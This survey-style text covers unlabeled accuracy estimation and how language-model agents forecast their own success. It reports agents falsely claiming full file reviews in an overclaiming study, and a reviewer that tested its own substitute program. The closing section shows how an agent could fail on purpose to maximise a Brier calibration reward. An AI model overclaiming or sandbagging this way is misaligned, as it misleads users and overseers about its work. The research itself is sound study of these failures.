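The algebra in the 2014 paper follows from its assumption that errors are independent across the whole list of questions. But independence for each true answer, which is what most people have in mind, does not guarantee independence across the whole list. This criticism applies to any judge biased towards one answer, such as a success detector that tends to pass doubtful attempts.

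Three judges provide enough information to correct the problem. Their yes-or-no answers to a question can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven of the frequencies are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of questions whose correct answer is yes, and each judge's accuracy on yes questions and on no questions. For judges that err independently given the correct answer, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues solve for these unknowns exactly. This gives two solutions, the true one and one in which every correct answer is reversed.

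Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, reach the same quantities with a method suited to larger groups of judges. They code yes as +1 and no as −1, and replace the agreement rate with the covariance, which subtracts the agreement that comes from the judges' general tendency to say yes. If m is the share of true yeses minus the share of true noes, the covariance of judges 1 and 2 is

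(1 − m²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1),

where π is a judge's balanced accuracy over the two kinds of question. In the example above, m is 0, the covariance is 0.16, and each judge's balanced accuracy comes out correctly as 70%. The judge's average answer then separates this figure into 90% and 50%. When m is unknown, the method estimates it from the way the answers of three judges vary together, or by trying possible values and keeping the one that makes the observed answers most probable.

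Jaffe and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of questions, n, grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the judges err independently given the true answer and that more than half of them beat chance. Three copies of one judge violate the independence assumption, and the method would rate them as perfect even if they made mistakes.

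They also used the estimated accuracies to weight the judges' votes. Ten classifiers, each trained on 200 examples, had to separate gamma rays from background signals in 19,000 telescope records. Over 30 repetitions, the weighted vote was clearly more accurate than a simple majority, even though the classifiers' errors were probably not fully independent. This result supports using the method to combine answers. It is weaker evidence that the accuracy estimates were right, because a weighted vote can work well with only roughly correct weights.

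### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Another approach uses calibration instead of independence. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks with the same design to classify images, then counted how often they disagreed on new images. If both networks have an error rate of 30%, they could disagree on between 0% of the images, if they make identical mistakes, and 60%, if they never misclassify the same image. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. The figures below are averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

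| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Networks that learned from the same images shared more of their mistakes, so their disagreement understated the error by about three percentage points.

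Jiang and colleagues proved that expected disagreement equals expected error if the group of networks is calibrated in aggregate. The group consists of all the networks that the training procedure could produce, and q is the share of them that give a particular answer to a particular image. The group is calibrated in aggregate if, among all image-answer pairs with the same q, a fraction q of the answers are correct. For instance, answers that 80% of the networks give should be right 80% of the time, and those that 20% give should be right 20% of the time.

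To see why this is enough, suppose N combinations have a share of q. Two networks drawn at random both give the answer in such a combination with probability q², so these combinations contribute Nq² to total agreement. Only the Nq combinations whose answer is true contribute to accuracy. A random network gives each of those answers with probability q, so they contribute Nq × q = Nq² to total accuracy. The two contributions are equal at every value of q, so expected agreement equals expected accuracy, and expected disagreement equals expected error.

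When 80% of the networks answer yes to each of a set of yes-or-no questions, two random networks disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them. If yes is right 80% of the time, the networks are calibrated, and a random network's error is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If yes is right only 60% of the time, the error rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%, but disagreement stays at 32%. Disagreement estimates the error of a single random network, which is higher than the majority answer's error of 20% in the calibrated case.

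When calibration is imperfect, disagreement and error can differ by at most the group's calibration error, which Jiang and colleagues define as the sum of the gaps between q and the fraction of true answers. For networks trained on different images from different starting weights, this limit was 0.044, while the actual difference was 0.012. The theorem applies to averages over many networks, though, and does not explain why a single pair usually gives a good estimate.

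Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof and raise a serious objection. They point out that expected disagreement is the error the group predicts for itself, given how it spreads its answers. The theorem therefore amounts to saying that predicted error equals actual error when the predictions are calibrated. Checking calibration on new data requires labeling some of it, and those labels could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this point and add that calibration may be a safe assumption when new data resemble the training data.

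Kirsch and Gal then tested whether calibration can be assumed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same categories from another source. On both sets, all three of their calibration measures worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10. The assumption is therefore least reliable on the unfamiliar or difficult inputs for which an agent most needs an estimate.

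In their results, actual error also rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off instead of continuing to widen. Disagreement in these tests was therefore useful for identifying which groups of images had more errors, even where it gave the wrong error rate. Jiang and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they trained networks on one style of image, such as photographs, and tested them on another. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement approximately matched error for most pairs of styles, but not from photographs to cartoons or between photographs and sketches.

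### What the answers can rule out

In work from 2024 and 2025, Corrada-Emmanuel determines which sets of accuracies are logically possible given the answers. The method makes no assumptions about independence or calibration and does not pick the most likely set.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) includes an example in which one judge answers ten yes-or-no questions. The judge's scorecard has three whole numbers: how many true answers are yes, how many of those the judge got right, and how many of the true noes it got right. Before anyone sees the judge's answers, 286 scorecards are possible. If the judge answers yes four times and no six times, it can have zero to four correct yeses and zero to six correct noes. Each combination fixes the number of true yeses, so 5 × 7 = 35 scorecards remain.

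One of the excluded scorecards has seven true yeses, three correct yeses and one correct no. The judge answered no six times, so if only one of those answers was correct, the true answer to the other five questions was yes. Adding the three correct yeses makes eight true yeses, which contradicts the seven on the scorecard.

The remaining 35 still include every total from zero to ten correct answers. We therefore can't learn anything about a single judge's overall accuracy from the number of yeses it gives without some knowledge of the answer key.

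Adding a second judge can reveal a failure without an answer key. Suppose judge A answers yes to nine of the ten questions and judge B answers yes to only one. A user requires each judge to be right more than half the time on questions whose correct answer is yes, and also on those whose correct answer is no. Judge A answers no only once, so it can meet the requirement only if at most one question has no as its correct answer. Judge B answers yes only once, so it can meet the requirement only if at most one question has yes as its correct answer. Both conditions cannot hold for ten questions, so at least one judge must fall short, which can trigger an alarm.

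The alarm does not show which judge is faulty. Judge A could be perfect if nine of the correct answers are yes, judge B could be perfect if only one is, and both could be poor in either case.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj applied the same test to three language models that graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as wrong, so it could have been right on more than half of the wrong answers only if there were fewer than 54 of them. GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 as wrong and only 47 as correct, so it could have been right on more than half of the correct answers only if there were fewer than 94 of them, and therefore more than 187 wrong ones. These conditions can't both hold, so the alarm went off.

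In fact, 237 of the answers were wrong and 44 were correct. Mistral Large recognised only 26 of the wrong answers, or 11%. GPT-4 Turbo recognised 89% of the wrong answers but only 21 of the correct ones, or 48%, so both graders failed the requirement. Claude Haiku, the third grader, met it. Comparing Claude Haiku with Mistral Large raised no alarm, because some possible answer keys would have allowed both to pass. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the graders are good.

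Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends the test to questions with three possible answers. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel drawn from the creators of a benchmark, each compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses and chose the first, the second or a tie. One grader chose the first response 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the other chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. For both to be right more than two-thirds of the time on every kind of comparison, the answer key could contain at most 5 firsts, 14 seconds and 4 ties. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must be right no more than two-thirds of the time on some kind. Corrada-Emmanuel sets this limit at 50%, but with a key of 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties, both graders could reach two-thirds on every kind. In fact, one grader recognised only one of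 the seven comparisons that human experts called ties, or 14%. The method puts an upper limit on the weakest accuracy but doesn't estimate how far below that limit it is.

Totals can also hide disagreement. Two judges who each answer yes to five out of ten questions have the same total, even if they give opposite answers to every question. Comparing their answers question by question reveals the conflict and, for yes-or-no questions, bounds their average accuracy. When two judges disagree, exactly one of them is right, so if they disagree on a share d of the questions, their average accuracy must lie between d/2 and 1 − d/2. The first two judges in the opening example disagree on 26% of the questions, so their average accuracy is between 13% and 87%. Assuming independence and better-than-chance accuracy narrows that range to a single value, 85%.

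This kind of alarm has no false positives as long as the questions have correct answers. If the task is ambiguous or the right answer is a matter of taste, the conflict may come from the test rather than the judges. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the human experts in the chatbot benchmark agreed with one another only about 80% of the time.

### One agent's repeated attempts

Repeated attempts by one agent are more like repeated answers from one judge than answers from separate judges. The attempts share the same weights, training data and sensors, so they differ only because of random choices during the attempt or small changes in the surroundings. Even if the random choices are independent, errors on different attempts are correlated across a set of questions, because a question that is hard on the first attempt is usually hard on the second.

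The effect on the three-judge formula is easy to calculate. If an agent's chance of success varies from question to question, so does b, and the formula returns

√(mean of b² over the questions)

instead of the mean of b. The square of this value exceeds the square of the true mean by exactly the variance of b. An agent that beats chance overall will therefore look more accurate than it is whenever some questions are harder for it than others.

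The table compares four agents that answer yes-or-no questions. All four are 70% accurate overall, and each attempt is an independent draw from the agent's own answers to that question.

| Agent's accuracy | Agreement between two attempts | Accuracy by the three-judge formula | Accuracy if disagreement equals error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 58% | 70% | 58% |
| 100% on two-fifths, 50% on the rest | 70% | 82% | 70% |
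| 100% on half, 40% on the rest | 76% | 86% | 76% |
| 100% on seven-tenths, 0% on the rest | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three-judge formula is right only for the first agent, which finds every question equally hard. The rule that disagreement equals error is right only for the second, which guesses evenly whenever it does not know the answer and is therefore calibrated. Jiang and colleagues note that their theorem covers this use because it applies to two answers sampled from any single calibrated network. Both methods give an accuracy estimate of 100% for the fourth agent, which is consistently wrong on 30% of the questions.

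Unmarked answers cannot show which row describes a real agent. A fifth agent that is always wrong on two-fifths of the questions and guesses on the rest would have an accuracy of 30%, but its attempts would match exactly as often as the second agent's on each question. More attempts would measure the agreement more precisely but would not help distinguish the two agents.

Agreement also depends on settings that have little to do with competence. A language model usually picks each word at random in proportion to its estimated probability, and a parameter called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so in principle every attempt at a question is identical and agreement is 100%. Comparing agreement over time is therefore meaningful only if the temperature stays fixed. Training can also change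 agreement, especially if it rewards the agent for matching its own majority answer.

An agent can learn more from agreement between its attempts if they use different evidence, as NELL's classifiers do. If glare makes a closed drawer look open, three looks through the same camera will give the same wrong answer. A robot that also pulls on the handle and measures the resistance has a second judgement that glare cannot affect. Separately trained networks are another option, although the CIFAR-10 results show that networks trained on the same images still share some mistakes.

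Agreement between attempts can be stronger evidence on open-ended questions, because wrong answers can differ from one another. If an agent's errors were spread evenly over 100 wrong numbers, two independent errors would match only 1% of the time, so a match would be strong evidence of a correct answer. A recurring mistake, such as forgetting to convert units, removes this advantage because it produces the same wrong number each time. Some tasks also have many correct solutions. Two programs can differ in every line and both work, so the agent should compare results, such as the programs' outputs or the final positions of blocks it moved, instead of the steps it took.

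Disagreement between attempts supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. When a task has only one correct answer, two different answers cannot both be right. So if two sets of attempts disagree on a share d of such tasks, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2, however strongly their errors are related. For example, an agent whose attempts disagree on 30% of the tasks was right at most 85% of the time, which is below a 90% threshold for mastery. If the attempts agree on every task, their accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

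## How well do language model agents predict their own success?

An agent built on a language model can state in words how likely it is to succeed. This takes one extra line of text and needs neither a goal check nor repeated attempts. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which tested whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. They called the estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know". Kaddour and colleagues extend it to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". Naming the capital of France only takes recall, whereas fixing a software bug takes a long series of edits, commands and tests, any of which can go wrong.

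### Ways to obtain an estimate

The most direct method is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, showed models a programming problem, told them not to solve it, and asked for the percentage chance that they would solve it correctly in one attempt. An agent can answer the same question before it starts, while it works, or after it finishes.

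Another method uses the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A common summary of these probabilities is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer had four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the geometric mean would be about 0.75 and the perplexity about 1.33. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, but predictable text can still be wrong, so a correct answer in unusual words can score worse than a familiar mistake. The method also needs access to the token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their proprietary models.

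An agent can also start a fresh copy of its model, give it the task and the finished work, and ask how likely the work is to be correct. The copy has no memory of the attempt, but it has the same weights, so it may miss the same mistakes.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) don't ask the model whether it will succeed. They predict success from its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes before each action. On Bash, SQL and Python tasks, with models of 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, this worked better than measures based on the model's output. However, fitting such a predictor requires past attempts with known outcomes.

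*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) compared several of these signals in five open-weight models, using three sets of questions that an agent has to research on the web. Confidence stated at the final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85, while four measures built from token probabilities averaged between 0.66 and 0.70. For two of the models, the paper also measured agreement across eight attempts. Stated confidence did better than every agreement measure on the two web-browsing sets, with about an eighth of the computation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, one agreement measure did better than stated confidence for both models (0.78 against 0.76, and 0.82 against 0.74).

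The same signals predicted success poorly earlier in the attempt. Halfway through, none had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In 87% of attempts at BrowseComp, one of the web-browsing sets, the agent switched to a new line of search at least once, so its confidence at the midpoint was often about a line of search it later dropped.

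### One hundred software repairs

Results for coding agents are much worse, even at the end of the task. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software issues that uses hidden tests to check whether a patch works. The average patch changes 107 lines in about four files. Three models at the frontier in early 2026 each attempted the tasks, and separate copies of each model estimated its chance of success.

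One copy read the issue and the code before any work began. Others read the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps. After the attempt, one copy reviewed the patch in the ordinary way, and another was told to look for bugs first. None of the copies could run the code.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
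| Mean forecast before work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean forecast after work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Every mean forecast in the table is well above the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts were 70% or higher, but only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%. The forecasts Gemini made before starting work averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from task to task.

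In all three models, forecasts made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than forecasts made after seeing the patch. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the intervals are too wide to establish this for any one model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who sees a plausible patch pays less attention to the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact name that it could not look up. After seeing the finished patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

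Broken benchmark tasks may have caused some of the failures. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, cite an OpenAI audit from July 2026 that judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken. If 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken and the agents failed all of them, success on the other 70 would be 50% for GPT, 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude. These rates are still far below the forecasts, so broken tasks could explain only part of the overconfidence. They would also add noise to the AUROC values.

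Forecasts made during the work looked more realistic on average. Between the 25% and 75% marks, the mean forecast fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which left Claude below its actual success rate. But the forecasts for successful and failed attempts fell together and stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell further on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38). Stopping the agent once its confidence dropped below some level would therefore have discarded successful attempts about as often as failed ones. Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with 22 successes the standard error is about 0.07. These models were only prompted for forecasts, whereas Hathidara trains agents to give such estimates at each step.

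### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The bug-finding prompt lowered the mean forecast by 12 to 15 points and gave the best calibration for all three models. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The reviews cost more, at $0.52 each compared with $0.23.

When most attempts fail, lowering every estimate of success by the same amount improves calibration but not the ranking of attempts. The prompt provides new information only if it lowers the estimates for failed attempts more than those for successful ones, so Kaddour and colleagues measured the two drops separately.

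For GPT, the drop was 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, so the prompt shifted everything about equally. Platt scaling, the curve-fitting correction described earlier, gave a much lower ECE than the prompt (0.01 against 0.30). For Gemini, the drop was 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and for Claude it was 8 and 16. The larger drops on failures raised their AUROCs by 0.06 and 0.09, which suggests better discrimination, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

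One failed patch shows how looking for bugs could improve predictions. The patch, for an online library catalogue, added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer saw a small change that matched the existing code and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced where the program assembled its output, found that the new field would never appear there, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

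The bug-finding prompt also reduced agreement between the models. Before the work began, all three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Models from three different companies can therefore share errors almost as much as copies of one model would, which limits what an assessor can learn by polling them.

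### Do models favour their own work?

If a reviewer favours text from its own model, a fresh instance of the same model will overrate the agent's work, and a different model should be more accurate. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches as well as their own.

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 74% | 51% |
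| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, which Kaddour and colleagues count as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points, and GPT had the higher success rate on the full set of tasks (35% against 22%), so GPT's preference may partly reflect better patches. The forecasts were too high in all four combinations of reviewer and patch author. Self-preference therefore cannot be the main reason for the overconfidence, and switching to another reviewer would not have removed it.

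### Trends across models

Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the researchers warned in the prompt that a failed attempt would be a very costly mistake. Most models did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed.

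More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily with general ability, and AUROC appeared to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, though several of their models ranked tasks better than most Claude models did. Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning for this test so that no model could solve a task before forecasting. Forecasts might differ when models can reason at length.

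A further experiment allowed reasoning and used longer tasks. Ten models and settings worked through 499 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and forecast their chance of success again after every call. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first raised AUROC, but it then rose slowly on tasks they failed too, and AUROC fell below its starting value. At the end, only four of the ten ranked the tasks significantly better than after their first step. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest.

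In this experiment, Claude's confidence gradually rose during the work, while Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence gradually fall. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the working agent itself for the estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a copy that read the agent's record. A steady rise or fall in confidence may therefore reflect how the researchers asked as much as the state of the work.

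### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models become more cautious after a few costly mistakes, as people often do. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a wrong one. Its prompt included the earlier contracts and their results. Half the tasks were solvable, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that accepted only those it would solve would average $0.50 per contract offered.

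Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning roughly nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Across the 512 sequences of contracts, every model's average forecast of success remained above 50% even at the ninth contract, although it could do only half of the tasks it had seen.

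Most of the added profit came from declining more contracts rather than from better forecasts. Suppose half the tasks are solvable, and each accepted contract earns $1 if the model succeeds and loses $1 if it fails. The model predicts a 90% chance of success on 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and an 80% chance on the rest. If it accepts anything above 50%, it takes every contract and breaks even. If it accepts only those above 85%, the same forecasts earn it 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract offered. An agent whose forecasts are far too high can therefore still make good decisions if it learns where to set its threshold.

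The models' decisions were also consistent with their stated probabilities. For each model, a probability threshold that depended only on its current profit predicted nearly all of its choices, and the thresholds implied that the models were risk-averse. The losses therefore came mainly from inflated forecasts.

The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for the two newest models. This made the test easier, because a model could do well by recognising tasks that are hard for all the models, without any information about its own abilities.

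### Effort and ability

Questions about something other than confidence may be a better way to find out what a model can do. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions, borrowed from psychology, on 12 models, including GPT-5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models answered questions from 38 tasks in eight areas such as coding, mathematics and translation. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: its confidence, effort, ability and understanding, and three qualities closer to emotion, such as how pleasant the task was. The study treated a high effort rating as a prediction of failure.

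Ratings of effort and ability usually distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than confidence did. On harder tasks, the best single rating raised AUROC over confidence by 0.067 for proprietary models and 0.089 for open ones. Choosing the best of seven ratings after the outcomes are known exaggerates the gain, but effort and ability were the best too regularly for this to explain all of it. Effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning. On tasks that mostly required recall, confidence and ability did better, which makes sense because remembering a fact wrongly takes no more effort than remembering it correctly. The emotional ratings added little.

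Effort ratings also seem to give some information about the model itself. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, whereas confidence varied much less consistently with size. Effort still predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for question and answer length, and largely did after they controlled for an outside rating of difficulty.

They also report that effort was better calibrated than confidence, but they had rescaled the ratings first. A raw effort rating of 3 out of 10 does not correspond to a particular chance of success until someone compares such ratings with outcomes. An agent could use raw effort ratings to decide which of its answers to check first, but it would need an audit sample to turn them into a competence estimate.

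The main ratings came after the answer. In a further test on the harder tasks, the models considered one or more of the ratings before answering and could then decline to answer. The table gives accuracy on the questions they answered.

| | Must answer | Considers confidence | Considers effort | Considers confidence, effort and ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
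| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |

Prompting Claude to consider effort helped it noticeably, but GPT did about equally well with any of the prompts. Some of Claude's improvement may come from better answers, since the model also reflects before answering. Gemini's ratings before the task were informative, yet it showed almost no ability to decline the questions it would get wrong, so an agent can produce a useful estimate and fail to act on it.

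### Models from June 2026 onward

Newer models still overestimate their chances before starting a task. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, collected forecasts for two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, forecast a success rate 13 percentage points too high on the easier set and 15 points too high on the harder one. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41 points. All three models forecast lower success rates on the harder set, but their actual success rates fell further.

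The largest gap between predicted and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving. They removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average forecast was a 62% chance of success, but it resolved only nine (10%), with computer-checked proofs.

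| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

Part of this gap arises because the model kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, which favoured problems whose chances it had overestimated. The forecasts were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. Four of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70. However, with only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.10, and the true uncertainty is greater because several of the solved problems shared a method.

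After answering research questions, models from this period judge their success more accurately, but they are still often too confident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its ratings were 90% or higher, which leaves little room to separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, spread its ratings more widely and was closer to calibrated.

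One recent model underrated its own performance. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then guess their score on hidden tests, from 0 to 100. In a preliminary study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, overrated their scores by about 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, guessing in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, usually underrated itself by more than 10 points.

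This may not mean that Opus 5 had better insight. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 averaged 61% and 65% on the tests, and their guesses were often near 80. Opus 5 averaged about 97%, and it guessed 86 for two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. A habit of guessing in the 80s would look like overconfidence in a weaker model and underconfidence in a stronger one. On one large program, Opus 5 scored 7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14.5, but both guessed around 70.

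An agent's final report is also a kind of self-assessment, because the agent uses it to tell the user whether the work is complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested 12 models on requests to review every file in a set. The agents left some files unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

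### Recognising a failed attempt

A predictor can reach a high AUROC by telling easy tasks from hard ones, without assessing the particular attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites one that reaches 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified before the agent starts, using only fixed properties of the task.

A forecast based only on the task may be accurate for one agent and far off for another. On one command-line task, Suvarna and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts thus sometimes reflected its limits, but a user could not have told from the number alone when they did.

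Cuadron and Gupta controlled for task difficulty by pairing each wrong program with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same request. Ten models reviewed 1,090 such pairs, one program at a time, and could write and run their own tests. The newest were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026. On average, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer had a balanced accuracy above 57.5%.

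These cases were difficult because an agent had already submitted the incorrect programs as finished, usually after its own tests had passed, so obvious mistakes would have been gone. But this is the kind of mistake an agent has to catch when it reviews its work before submitting it.

On short programs, review can catch many more errors. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 solutions to simple programming problems. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, though it also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. Its ability to run code contributed less to this result than one might expect, because in 168 of the 171 runs in which it used commands, it first replaced the program with its own version and ran only that, which provided no evidence about the original.

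Agents leave some mistakes unrepaired that they could fix, because they don't notice them. In a chain of 20 requests on the same software, Cuadron and Gupta found that when nobody told agents anything was wrong, they repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request. After a single message that verification had failed, with no indication of where, they repaired 28% to 60%.

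## Can an agent be trained to judge its competence accurately?

Without special training, language model agents usually overestimate their chances of success. Training could correct this by rewarding accurate forecasts. The agent should get the most reward for stating its true probability of success, and it should never get more reward by doing the task badly.

### Why the Brier reward favours the true probability

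Suppose an agent states a confidence c in its attempt, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier reward is 1 − (c − Y)². If the true probability of success is p, the agent earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. The expected reward is therefore

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p + 2pc − c²,

and completing the square gives

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

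For a fixed p, the stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p and negative otherwise. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, 0.70 by stating 0% and 0.63 by stating 70%.

Squaring the error is essential. If the reward were 1 − |c − Y|, the same agent would earn 0.58 on average by stating 30% and 0.70 by stating 0%. Training on that reward would teach it to state 0% whenever its chance of success was below one half and 100% whenever it was above.

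The Brier reward also favours discrimination. In the earlier example, Agent C, which separates the promising tasks from the hopeless ones, would average a reward of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for Agent B. An agent that cannot tell its tasks apart does best by stating its overall success rate every time, as Agent B does.

### Failing on purpose

The derivation treats p, the agent's chance of success, as fixed, but an agent that also carries out the task can change it. If the agent reports p honestly, its expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when p is one half and 1 when success or failure is certain. An agent with a 30% chance of success therefore earns 0.79 on average by trying, but it can earn 1 by failing on purpose and reporting 0%, which would make its self-assessment perfect but its work useless.

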